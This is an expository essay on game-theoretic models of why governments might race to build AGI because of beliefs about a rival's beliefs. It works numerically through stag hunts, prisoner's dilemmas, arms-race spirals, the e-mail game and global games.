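# Racing Driven by Beliefs About a Rival's AGI Beliefs

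## What does it mean to race because of what a rival believes?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Many writers on AGI think the first country to build it would win the decisive prize, a lasting military or economic advantage over its rivals. The strongest form of this is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, but a government can expect much less than that and still think the prize is worth a race.

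In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose such a race and identify four assumptions in the case for it: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while competitors do not gains the decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who has that advantage, and that some other country is already racing or is likely to start. The first three concern AI and its consequences, and a government's own views on them are its first-order beliefs. The fourth concerns another government, so judging it requires higher-order beliefs about what the other government believes, what the other believes the first believes, and so on.

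The four usually occur together, but they don't have to. Imagine two governments that have each privately concluded that AGI is decades off and would be content with a moderate research programme. Each sees the other's data centres, reads its speeches, and suspects that the other expects AGI soon and will therefore start a crash programme. If both act on that suspicion, an outsider will see the same spending and secrecy as if both were convinced that AGI was near. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by its motive, the aim of reaching AGI before anyone else, which would exclude this case. To ask whether beliefs about a rival can produce a race by themselves, we have to define racing as the all-out build-up, whatever the reason for it.

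### The game

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes a simple game for wars and arms races that fits this case unchanged. Two governments each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. Racing costs c. A government that races alone also gains G, and one that holds back while its rival races loses L. If both hold back, each gets 0. With G = 10, L = 60 and c = 30, one government's payoffs are as follows, and the other's mirror them.

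| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −60 |
| **Race** | −20 (10 − 30) | −30 |

The numbers are invented, and the preferences they illustrate depend only on c lying between G and L. Because the cost of racing (c) exceeds the gain from racing alone (G), a government that is sure its rival will show restraint prefers restraint too (0 against −20). Because c is smaller than the loss from being left behind (L), a government that is sure its rival will race prefers to race (−30 against −60). A government with these preferences is a conditional type. Its rival's racing makes its own racing more attractive, and economists call actions with that property strategic complements.

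The loss L need not come from AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that someone who denies that AGI would give a decisive advantage can still think that AI progress brings substantial benefits against international competitors. But we would need a separate explanation for why that person would put the loss as high as 60.

Most of the time a government is sure of neither thing. Let p be the probability it gives to the rival's holding back. Holding back is then worth −(1 − p)L on average, and racing is worth pG − c. Holding back is at least as good when

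p ≥ (L − c) / (L − G) = (60 − 30) / (60 − 10) = 0.6.

So a government in this position holds back only if it is at least 60% sure that the rival will do the same. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to race or hold back, it expects −30 from restraint and −25 from racing, so it races, even though it prefers mutual restraint to the other three outcomes.

The required confidence depends on the payoffs. Raising L from 60 to 90 increases it to 75%, and so does raising G from 10 to 20 instead, so temptation matters as well as fear. A government's view of AGI affects its choice through G, L and c, while its view of the rival affects it through p. The races at issue here are those that start because p is too low, between governments whose own G is modest.

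### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If both governments have the payoffs in the table and both know it, the game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag to the rabbit, but none should stay at his post if the others won't.

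Now give both governments a real expectation of the prize, so that the gain from racing alone is 50 instead of 10. Racing alone is now worth 20, which beats 0, and racing still beats holding back when the rival races. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, and each ends up with −30 when it could have had 0. That is the prisoner's dilemma. A government with such payoffs because it expects the prize is a believer. (Baliga and Sjöström produce the same type by lowering c below G, and the comparison comes out the same way.)

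The two games look alike from the outside, but beliefs play different roles in them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, the argument for the selfish move in that game holds as long as each player knows his own payoffs. Two believers would therefore race even if neither knew the other's opinions, and reassuring one about the other would achieve nothing.

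Much recent writing on AI assumes the prisoner's dilemma from the start. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of strategic scenarios, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also start from a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They then argue that the advantage from AGI is less certain and the dangers of a race greater than its advocates think, and cut the 4 to 3 and the 2 to 1. They conclude that racing no longer dominates, but this is true only of strict dominance. They ask readers to take only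 the order of the numbers seriously, and in that order racing alone now ties with mutual restraint. A government that races therefore still never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if the rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only if the value of racing alone falls below that of mutual restraint.

Some cases fall between two believers and two doubters. If one government is a believer and its rival is a conditional type that knows this, both race. The conditional type races only because of what the other believes, though the believer does expect the prize.

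Governments A and B can end up racing even when both doubt AGI and both are conditional types. Here A's doubts are public but B's are private, and A puts the chance that B is a believer at 45%. Even if a doubting B would hold back, A expects a payoff of −27 from restraint and −24.5 from racing, so A races. B knows that A doubts AGI and so has no reason to fear A's ambitions. But if B also knows how A regards it, B can predict that A will race, and then B has to race too. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general result that when one side's suspicion of the other passes the threshold, and both know that it does, racing is the only equilibrium, however trustworthy the suspicious side is known to be. A races because of a second-order belief, its guess about what B expects, and B races because of a third-order belief, its knowledge of that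 guess.

### From Hobbes to Jervis

Thomas Hobbes set out this reasoning long before it was formalized. In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) on the "Natural Condition of Mankind", he argued that people who cannot trust one another have no better protection than to strike first. He called this mistrust "diffidence". He added that some men enjoy conquest and pursue it beyond what their safety requires, which forces people who would otherwise be content to stay "within modest bounds" to increase their own power in order to survive. Baliga and Sjöström read this as a stag hunt in which a few players might be of a type that always attacks. In an AGI race, the believers correspond to Hobbes's few conquerors, and the conditional types to his modest majority.

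Three centuries later, John Herz and Herbert Butterfield arrived at almost the same idea at almost the same time. Herz named it the security dilemma: groups that arm to be safe make others less safe, and the others arm in reply, which starts the cycle again. Butterfield, a historian, wrote in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) that people in the middle of a fight see only the enemy's sins, and that historians looking back often find a "terrible predicament" behind the quarrel. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Butterfield thought this predicament was so hard to escape because one side's leaders could not enter into the other side's "counter-fear". They know that they mean no harm, and cannot see how anyone could doubt it. That is a mistake about higher-order beliefs. A government that makes it takes the rival's frightened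 reply for ambition and sees its suspicions confirmed. Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming this, but *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* records that Herz disagreed.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether a small risk of attack can grow as each side worries about what the other is worried about. In his famous example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder means to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar means to shoot, and so on without end.

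His answer was more sceptical than the story suggests. In the version that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gave each player a fixed chance of attacking for no good reason and made both chances public. Peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. When each side had a 20% chance of an unreasoned attack, calculating players still held back. At 80% both attacked. The switch came at 50%, and fear did not build on itself either below or above that point. Either the basic risk was enough by itself to make a player attack, or the players had no basis for higher-order fears. Schelling got a real spiral only when he replaced calculation with a model in which each player's nervousness increased the other's. The result depends heavily on the risks being public. Schelling chose that assumption deliberately,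 because otherwise he would have had to specify what each player guessed about the risks and about the other's guesses.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked what makes restraint more likely in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. He thought the fear of holding back alone drives the security dilemma most strongly. A starving hunter will go for the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, and a state that one defeat could destroy is in the same position. In the running example, this corresponds to a high L. Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared three possibilities, in which Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build, and he favoured building. He did not mention the possibility that neither builds, which corresponds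 to the zero in the running example's table.

### Three ways in which neither side can expect AGI

"Neither government expects AGI soon" sounds like one situation. It covers at least three, and the difference lies in who knows it.

The distinction that matters is between a thing everyone knows and a thing that is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains it with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student may know this while thinking that he alone does. Once a student says it aloud, each knows that the others know, knows that they know he knows, and so on without end. The announcement gives nobody any news about the instructor, and yet it changes what the students can expect of one another. Applied to the two governments, this gives three readings:

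- **(a)** Neither expects AGI soon, but each gives some chance that the other does.
- **(b)** Each knows that the other does not expect AGI soon, but this is not common knowledge.
- **(c)** It is common knowledge that neither expects AGI soon.

All three simplify by treating a government that doubts AGI as a conditional type. A government might doubt AGI and race anyway because ordinary AI is worth the effort, or it might expect AGI and hold back for fear of losing control of AGI.

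Reading (a) describes the situation of A and B above, at least on A's side. If the suspicion is over 40%, a single step of reasoning leads to the race. A smaller suspicion leads to it only if the step repeats, as fear spreads from the governments closest to racing to those less inclined to race.

Reading (b) is stranger, because two governments could race even though each knows the other thinks AGI is far away. Suppose each government's spies have stolen the other's secret forecast, and neither knows that its own has leaked. A has read that B thinks AGI is far away, so A has no reason to fear that B will race in the hope of building it. But as far as A knows, B still thinks A expects AGI soon. B may therefore be about to race in self-defence, and if A thinks this is more than 40% likely, A should race too. B can reason the same way about A. Each is wrong only about what the other thinks it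 believes. The theory of global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, addresses how many levels up a chain of beliefs about beliefs such a doubt can be and still cause a race.

Under reading (c), both governments are conditional types and both know it, so neither has reason to suspect the other of being anything else. The game is the plain stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both hold back and another in which both race. (Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention a third, in which both choose at random, but ignore it.) Racing is still possible because a conditional type that expects its rival to race will race too. Schelling ruled this out by assuming that players who saw that joint restraint was best for both would choose it. He admitted that the assumption was doubtful where restraint is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, since somebody might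 then attack to be safe. Jervis was less confident in general, and held that actors who know they share a goal may still fail to reach it. In the running example, each government must be 60% sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself, and common knowledge that nobody expects AGI does not by itself make them that sure. In a race under (c), each side would build up only because of the other's build-up, and either equilibrium would confirm the expectations that led to it.

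## How can a small chance that the rival expects AGI make both sides race?

Under reading (a), neither government expects AGI soon, but each sees some chance that the other does. The chance needed to make both sides race depends on which types of rival a government considers possible. It must be large if the government considers only believers and conditional types much like itself, but 2% may be enough if it also considers every type in between.

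### Two types of rival

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, modeled the security dilemma as a game between states that cannot tell whether the other is greedy or only wants security. He showed that an arms build-up gives a rival good reason for fear even if neither side is biased. In the simplest version of this idea, from Acemoglu and Wolitzky, a government is either a believer, which always races, or a conditional type, which has the payoffs of the running example. Each government knows only its own type.

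Suppose the conditional types on both sides intend to hold back, so that only a believer would race. A conditional type still has to be at least 60% sure that its rival will hold back, so q, the chance that the rival is a believer, must satisfy

q ≤ (c − G) / (L − G) = (30 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.4.

Both governments have to pass this test, so A's 45% suspicion of B was enough to make both of them race. Only new information about B would help, since B already accepts A's good intentions and doesn't need more proof of them.

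When the chance that the rival is a believer is below 40%, restraint can last in the model, although everyone racing is also an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt. Kydd concluded, in later work quoted by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, that races between two states that only want security should be a small share of the conflicts we observe. On this account, a government that puts the chance of a believer at 5%, or even 20%, has no good reason to race on that basis alone.

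### A range of rivals

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, dropped the assumption that all conditional types are alike and let the cost of racing vary continuously. Each government knows its own cost but not its rival's, and both know how likely each level of cost is. Because there are only two governments, these likelihoods represent what each thinks the other might be, rather than shares of a population.

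The cost is net of any private benefit from racing, so it is low for a government that expects the decisive prize. A believer is a government whose net cost is below G. A government whose net cost is just above G would rather hold back only if it is almost sure that its rival will too. Such a government might give AGI a modest chance, want the prestige of leading, or have an important constituency to please. A government near the top of the range would race only if it were almost certain that its rival would.

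Baliga and Sjöström later worked out the case in which the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to some maximum C. Suppose a government expects its rival to race if the rival's cost is below x. The chance of that is x/C. Restraint is then worth −(x/C)L and racing is worth (1 − x/C)G − c, so the government races if

c < G + (x/C)(L − G).

The right-hand side is the best-reply cutoff. If we first assume that nobody races, x is zero and the cutoff is G, because believers race anyway. Using G as the new x raises the cutoff to include governments that race for fear of believers, and using that higher cutoff as x raises it again. A government can reason through these steps before making a single decision, without anyone building anything in between.

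With G = 10, L = 60 and C = 50, the cutoff is 10 + x. The chance that a rival is a believer is 20%. A government with a cost of 15 is not a believer, but with that 20% chance it expects −12 from restraint and −7 from racing, so it races, as does every government with a cost below 20. This raises the chance that a rival will race to 40%. A government with a cost of 25 then expects −24 from restraint and −19 from racing, so it races too. The cutoff rises from 10 to 20, 30, 40 and finally 50, at which point every government races.

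Two governments each have a cost of 45, and each would hold back unless it thought the rival at least 70% likely to race. Neither expects a prize worth racing for, and each sees only a 20% chance that the other is a believer. Yet both race, and each loses 45 when it could have lost nothing. A government with a cost in the teens would race for fear of a believer. One with a cost in the twenties would race for fear of one in the teens, and one in the thirties for fear of one in the twenties. The two governments, at 45, race for fear of one in the thirties.

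Everyone can still race when believers are much rarer than this. If G is 1, only governments with costs below 1 would gain from racing alone, and the chance of meeting one is 2%. The cutoff becomes 1 + 1.18x and rises slowly at first, from 1 to 2.2, 3.6 and 5.2. But each increase is 18% larger than the one before it, so the 14th cutoff passes 50 and everyone races. If G is 0.1, the chance of meeting a believer is only one in 500, but the argument reaches the same result in 26 steps.

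If costs instead run up to 100 and G is 10 again, the cutoff is 10 + x/2, which rises through 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 and converges to 20. A government therefore races with a probability of 20%. Half of that comes from believers and half from governments that race only out of fear, and the chance that both sides race is just 4%. In general, the cutoff converges to GC / (C − (L − G)) when C is greater than L.

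| Highest cost (C) | Gain from racing alone (G) | Chance of a believer | Chance of a type that never races | Chance that a government races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| 70 | 10 | 14% | 14% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 40% | 20% |

The fear stops spreading because governments with costs above 60 never race, since for them racing is worse than being left behind. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, describe the calming spiral that such governments set off. When C is 100, a government with a cost of 50 has at least a 40% chance of facing a rival that never races, which is enough for it to hold back too. This makes restraint safer for governments with somewhat lower costs. The highest cost at which anyone might race falls from 60 to 40, 30 and 25, and approaches the same 20 from above. As the table shows,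 even a 14% chance that the rival is a type that never races cuts the probability of racing to one half.

How far fear can spread therefore depends heavily on whether doubt about AGI makes a government a conditional type or one that never races. A government never races if it thinks it would lose little from a rival pursuing AGI alone, and the more likely such governments are, the less fear can spread.

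### Why the two models disagree

A 20% chance that the rival is a believer makes everyone race in the continuous model with C = 50, but it is only half the chance needed to rule out restraint in the two-type model. The results differ because the continuous model includes governments with intermediate costs. Suppose instead that the rival is a believer with probability 20% and otherwise has a cost of exactly 30. Believers race, which raises the cutoff to 20, but no governments have costs between 10 and 20, so racing spreads no further.

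Now suppose that the rival is a believer with probability 20%, has a cost of 18 with probability 25%, and has a cost of 30 with probability 55%. A government with a cost of 18 races if it puts the chance of a racing rival above 16%, so the 20% chance of a believer is enough to make it race. That raises the chance of a racing rival to 45%, which is enough to make governments with a cost of 30 race too. The chance of a believer is the same as before. An analyst who estimates only that chance can be badly wrong about whether both sides will race, because the waverers matter as much.

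The result does not need a uniform distribution. Baliga and Sjöström proved in 2004 that everyone races, however small G is, if the chance of a cost at or below c is at least c/L for every possible c. If L is 60, for example, the condition requires at least a 10% chance of a cost of 6 or less and at least a 50% chance of a cost of 30 or less. If low costs are too rare to meet this condition and G is small enough, an equilibrium with some restraint exists.

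Where the condition holds, racing is the only equilibrium. The two governments can't hope to settle on restraint, as they might in the stag hunt, unless they can talk first. Baliga and Sjöström show that talking can prevent nearly all races when believers are rare enough. The argument also depends on both costs being private. If everyone knew that A's cost was 30, A would only have to fear that B was a believer, and if the chance of that was 20%, A could hold back. B would know this and could hold back too, unless it was a believer. Making one side's cost public therefore removes the spiral, but the two-type threshold still applies, so A would still race if it put the chance of a believer at 45%.

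Both sides can end up racing without anyone making a mistake. Jervis thought the spiral worked partly because the actors did not understand it, but in the continuous model their understanding drives it. A government with a cost of 45 would hold back if it considered only the 20% chance that its rival is a believer. The model's reliance on further reasoning is also a reason to be wary of its most dramatic version. When the chance of a believer is 2%, three steps of reasoning raise the chance of racing only to 7%, and it is hard to picture a cabinet working through fourteen steps.

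### Independence and common knowledge of the odds

The 2004 model treats the two governments' costs as independent, so a government can't learn anything about its rival's cost from its own. Baliga and Sjöström defend this assumption by pointing out that the cost of arming depends on a leader's other goals, domestic politics and how much the country values prestige. That seems reasonable for nuclear weapons in the 1990s but less convincing for AGI, because both governments can read much of the same research and watch many of the same systems improve. If this evidence convinces a government that AGI is coming, that government should expect its rival to become more convinced too.

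In their 2009 paper, they let the two sides' types be correlated and found that this could either add to the fear or limit it. A government that is almost a believer now thinks its rival is probably similar, which strengthens the fear where it begins. A government with firmer doubts is less pessimistic about its rival, which works against the spread. If the correlation is strong, too little uncertainty may remain to settle the outcome, and both racing and restraint may again be possible. (The information structure of global games is an exception, since very closely correlated types there lead back to a single outcome.) For two governments that doubt AGI, some correlation is probably good news, since each can take its own doubt as weak evidence that the other doubts it too.

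The same paper considers two sides with unequal reputations. Suppose everyone knows that B is more inclined to race, so B's cost lies between −10 and 90, and A's between 0 and 100. With G = 10 and L = 60, A races at any cost below 26.7 and B at any cost below 23.3. At a cost of 25, A would race and B would not, because A, which has the milder reputation, has more to fear from its rival.

The models also assume that the distribution of costs is common knowledge. Suppose costs actually run from 0 to 100, but each government wrongly thinks that the other is certain there will be a race. Each then expects any rival with a cost below 60 to race, which it thinks has a 60% chance of happening, so its own cutoff rises from 20 to 40. This mistake about what the rival expects doubles the chance of racing, even though the chance of a believer is still 10%.

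Even governments that agree on the odds may not be able to predict what will happen. Baliga's lecture slides *Mutual Fear and Conflict* (2023) give a condition that guarantees a single outcome when both believers and types that never race are possible. In the running example, it requires every five-point band of costs to contain less than 10% of the probability. If costs are more tightly clustered, there may be several equilibria. The slides also show that this escalation depends on L, the loss from being left behind, being greater than G, the gain from racing alone. If G were larger, fear of a believer would make some doubters back down, and their caution would embolden others.

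Nobody has measured these distributions for governments considering AGI. A continuous range of opinion is surely more realistic than two types, since officials can give AGI a 10% or a 30% chance. But a race that includes every possible government also requires that none of them would rather be left behind than race, which is much harder to believe.

### More than one move

Real governments choose repeatedly and can respond to each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider what happens if A moves first and B responds. If B sees A's choice clearly, A knows that B will certainly race if A does, but will race after restraint only if B is a believer. A then expects −30 from racing and −60q from restraint, so it can tolerate a suspicion of up to 50% instead of 40%. But if B mistakes restraint for racing more than one time in six, restraint is harder for A than when both sides choose at once.

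In a repeated version of the game, the governments take turns going first and care only about the current round. If both can see when one of them has misread a move, two conditional types eventually recognise each other and settle on restraint. If misreadings are private, A cannot tell whether B is racing out of ambition or because B misread A's restraint, and the two can end up racing permanently. This happens with substantial probability even when misreadings are very rare. Kydd's conclusion that such races should be uncommon therefore does not carry over to repeated play.

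Governments that care about later rounds have a reason for restraint that all these models leave out. In a doctoral thesis, *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) repeated the Baliga-Sjöström game with uniform costs indefinitely. In the equilibrium he found, governments that held back in the first round keep doing so as long as nobody has raced. Once anyone races, every government races from then on, apart from those that never would. A government tempted to race must therefore weigh a short lead against the race it would start. If governments value the next round at more than half as much as the current one, no conditional type starts a race, and some believers hold back too.

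With C = 100, G = 10, L = 60 and each round worth 90% of the one before, Balsgaard's formula gives a cutoff of about 5, compared with 20 when the game is played once. A believer with a cost of 8 would make 2 in the first round by racing against a restrained rival. But over the whole game, it expects about −35 from racing and −7 from restraint. With C = 50, where everyone raced in the single-move game, the same reasoning gives a cutoff of about 1.

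Types that never race make others less inclined to race in the single-move game, but in the repeated game they make racing more tempting because they will not retaliate. If L falls from 60 to 50, so that the chance of a type that never races rises from 40% to 50%, the cutoff falls from 20 to about 17 in the single-move game and rises from about 5 to about 6 in the repeated game. Balsgaard advises states to make their restraint conditional and to say so.

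He cites the slow spread of nuclear weapons as support. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but in 2015 there were nine. That record fits the model, but it also fits the other explanations he lists, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and domestic politics. He also proves only that an equilibrium with this much restraint exists, not that governments would end up in it.

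The larger difficulty for AGI is that a government that starts late might never catch up. In Balsgaard's game, it loses 60 for one round and then catches up by racing, but the decisive prize is by definition a lead that the other side cannot close. A believer therefore has little reason to fear retaliation, and a government that suspects the believer is right cannot safely wait. A government that really doubts AGI can wait, because it expects to lose only one round by starting late. If both governments doubt AGI, a 20% chance that the other is a believer is a much weaker reason to race than the single-move game implies.

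## Can two governments race when each knows the other does not expect AGI soon?

Under reading (b), each government knows that the other thinks AGI is far off, but this is not common knowledge. In the case of the stolen forecasts, the remaining doubt was about what B thought A believed. If spies resolved that doubt and the next one, another would remain about what one government thinks the other believes. Some models still predict a race when the remaining doubt is dozens of steps along this chain of beliefs about beliefs, though only for certain payoffs and certain kinds of information.

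### The e-mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes how two players can know a great deal about each other's knowledge and still behave as if they knew almost nothing. In an AGI version of the game, two governments initially think the decisive prize is equally likely to be near or far off. If it is near, the gain from racing alone (G) is 40 instead of 10, so each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If it is far off, the payoffs are the same as in the running example, and the game is a stag hunt.

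Only A learns whether the prize is far off. If it is, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 5% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each government can count the messages its own computer sent and received, but cannot tell whether the last one it sent arrived.

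After a dozen messages, both governments know that the prize is far off, know that the other knows, and so on for about a dozen levels, yet both still race. If B has received nothing, by far the most likely reason is that A sent nothing because the prize is near, so B races. Now suppose A knows the prize is far off but has had no reply. Either its own message got lost, which had a 5% chance, or the message arrived and B's reply got lost, which had a 4.75% chance. A therefore thinks it 51% likely that B received nothing and will race. A would hold back only if it were at least 60% sure that B would too, so A also races. If B has received one message but no answer to its reply, it faces the same odds about A, and the argument repeats for any number of messages.

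A more reliable line would not help. A reply can get lost only if the government's last message arrived, so the message is always slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply. Even if only one message in a million is lost, the chance that the rival is one step behind, and will race, stays just above 50%.

Confirmations can even make restraint harder. *Informational Breadth, Epistemic Depth, and Fragility* (Balasubramaniam, 2026) models two players who each may or may not learn the true state, and those who do can send a limited number of confirmations. The paper is about financial panics, and the action that spreads in it is harmless (not attacking a bank), but the same reasoning applies if that action is replaced with racing. Its numerical example has the same 40% threshold as the running example. Without confirmations, two informed governments could hold back once each was more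 than 60% likely to be informed. That figure rises to 75% with one round of confirmations that fail half the time, and to 92% with three rounds. A government that waits for several confirmations and gets none takes the silence as a sign that its rival never learned the truth.

### Global games

Governments read the evidence about AGI for themselves, each slightly differently, rather than learning about it from a single automatic message. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) models this more ordinary source of doubt. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a range of possibilities, and each player observes them with a small private error. The paper proves that in games with two players and two actions, as the error shrinks towards zero, the players must choose according to risk dominance.

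In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to take either of its two actions. In the running example, that action is racing (−25, against −30 for restraint), although both governments would prefer mutual restraint.

Suppose that racing costs both governments the same amount c, but each estimates c with a small error. A government whose estimate is well below 10 races whatever its rival does, and one whose estimate is well above 60 never races. Governments switch from racing to holding back at a cutoff between these values. A government whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it thinks the rival has a 50% chance of racing. It must also be indifferent between racing and holding back. At those odds, holding back has an expected payoff of −30 and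 racing has an expected payoff of 5 − c, so the cutoff is c = 35.

Both governments therefore race when the cost is 30, even if each has measured it almostper­fectly. If the cost were common knowledge, they could hold back. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, stress that this result holds however small the measurement error is. The theory requires only that, for some possible payoffs, one action would be best regardless of what the rival did.

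In Baliga and Sjöström's spiral, each government is unsure of its rival's cost. In a global game, both governments face the same facts, and each knows roughly what the other has seen. Each is still unsure how the other interprets those facts, how the other thinks its rival interprets them, and so on.

### Acharya and Ramsay's theorem

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, used this kind of uncertainty to settle part of an argument in international relations theory. Offensive realists hold that even two states that want only security will fail to trust each other. Defensive realists reply that such states should be able to cooperate if each recognizes that the other wants only security. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, the two states fail to cooperate even though each recognizes this about the other.

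The model has a single number, s, which in the original model represents the balance between offensive and defensive weapons. For an AGI race, s can measure how far off the decisive prize is. If s is zero or less, the prize is near, G is 40 and racing dominates. If s is above zero, the governments are in the stag hunt of the running example. In the simplest version, A sees s exactly, while B's reading is off by at most ξ, with every error in that range equally likely. (The result is the same if both see s with independent errors.) Before seeing their readings, both governments consider every value of s equally likely, so each thinks the rival's reading is within ξ of its own and equally likely to be above or below it.

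Let ξ be 1. A government with a reading above 1 is certain that no prize is near. With a reading above 2, it is also certain that its rival is certain of this. With a reading above 3, it is also certain that its rival is certain that the first government is certain. A government with a reading of 4.5 is certain through four levels, so it easily satisfies reading (b).

According to the theorem, no government holds back, whatever its reading and however small the error. If some governments did hold back, one of them would have the lowest reading. (If there is no exact lowest, the same argument works for one very close to it.) That government would think there is a 50% chance that its rival's reading is lower than its own. Any rival with a lower reading races, so the government would be at most 50% sure that its rival will hold back. It needs to be 60% sure, so it would do better to race, which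 contradicts the assumption that it holds back.

Acharya and Ramsay also work out the beliefs behind the race one at a time. To hold back, A must be at least 60% sure of each of these:

- **Condition 0:** B's reading is above −1. (With any lower reading, B would be certain that the prize is near.)
- **Condition 1:** B is at least 60% sure that A's reading is above −1.
- **Condition 2:** B is at least 60% sure that A is at least 60% sure that B's reading is above −1.

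The conditions continue in this way without end. A meets condition 0 if its own reading is at least −0.8, because B's reading then lies between −1.8 and 0.2, and 60% of that range is above −1. B needs a reading of −0.8 for the same reason. To be 60% sure that B has one, A needs a reading of −0.6, which is what condition 1 requires. Each further condition adds 0.2. In general, with p as the required confidence, condition n needs a reading of at least

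nξ(2p − 1) − 2ξ(1 − p) = 0.2n − 0.8.

| Condition | Lowest reading that meets it |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 4.4 |
| 27 | 4.6 |

The government with a reading of 4.5 meets every condition up to 26, fails condition 27, and races. A government with a higher reading also races, because it fails a later condition. Smaller errors do not prevent this. If ξ is 0.01, a reading of 4.5 makes a government certain through 449 levels, but each condition raises the required reading by only 0.002, and the government still fails condition 2,255.

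These governments lack what Monderer and Samet called common p-belief. A claim is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks there is a probability of at least p that everyone thinks this, and so on without end. Restraint in the running example requires common 60% belief that the prize is far off. Morris and Shin show that in a simple global game, if p is more than one half, players never have common p-belief that the state is above any particular value, although they can if p is lower.

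Moderate confidence at every level can therefore prevent a race when knowledge at many levels does not. Suppose two governments have no private information, only a public estimate that gives a 70% chance that the prize is far off. The average gain from racing alone is then 19, which is less than the cost of 30. Both can hold back, because neither has any reason to think that the other sees the situation differently. They are much less sure about AGI than the government with a reading of 4.5, but they are better able to avoid a race.

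### What the result depends on

If the cost of racing rises from 30 to 40, and G is 50 when the prize is near so that racing still dominates there, the confidence needed for restraint falls to (60 − 40) / (60 − 10) = 0.4. At even odds, restraint is now worth −30 and racing −35, so restraint is risk-dominant. The conditions now require lower and lower readings (−1.2, −1.4, −1.6 and so on), so a government that meets condition 0 meets all the others. If the two governments' errors are independent, there is an equilibrium in which every government with a reading above zero holds back. Everyone racing is also an equilibrium, so restraint becomes possible but not certain.

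Risk dominance determines whether the governments race because each thinks its rival is equally likely to be more or less alarmed than itself. Acharya and Ramsay point out that this symmetry is a special case. Their general condition for a race is that, at every reading where the prize could still be far off, a government puts the chance that its rival is more alarmed above 1 − p. At a cost of 40, that means above 60%. If each government thought its rival was 65% likely to be more alarmed, both would race even though restraint was risk-dominant. The e-mail game produces suspicions this strong if half the messages get lost, because a government that has received no reply then thinks its rival is two-thirds likely to be a step behind.

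The model also keeps the loss from being left behind (L) at 60 however distant the prize is, which is a strong assumption for AGI. If L fell below 50 beyond some distance, restraint would become risk-dominant there. Governments whose readings put the prize beyond that distance could hold back, and fear would spread only among those that thought it fairly close.

Acharya and Ramsay do not claim that these conditions are common. They think their assumptions fit the crisis before the First World War but not the one before the Second, when Germany really was dissatisfied with its position. They leave open when the first kind of crisis arises. They also show that talking often fails to prevent the race in their model.

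### Temptation and fear

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) separates two motives for attack. The predatory motive is what a player would gain by attacking instead of staying peaceful when its opponent is peaceful. The pre-emptive motive is what it would gain by attacking when its opponent is attacking too. In the running example, the predatory motive is −20, because racing alone is worth 20 less than mutual restraint. The pre-emptive motive is 30, because a government loses 30 if both race and 60 if only its rival does.

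If the payoffs are common knowledge, peace can last whenever the predatory motive is negative. The pre-emptive motive doesn't matter, because players who have settled on peace do not expect an attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel use "strategic risk" for the case where each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Peace between equals can then last only if the two motives add up to less than zero. In the running example they add up to 10, so peace cannot last. At a cost of 40, they add up to −30 + 20 = −10, and it can. This condition is the risk-dominance test in another form, and it means that a government with no wish to exploit its rival can still be too afraid to hold back.

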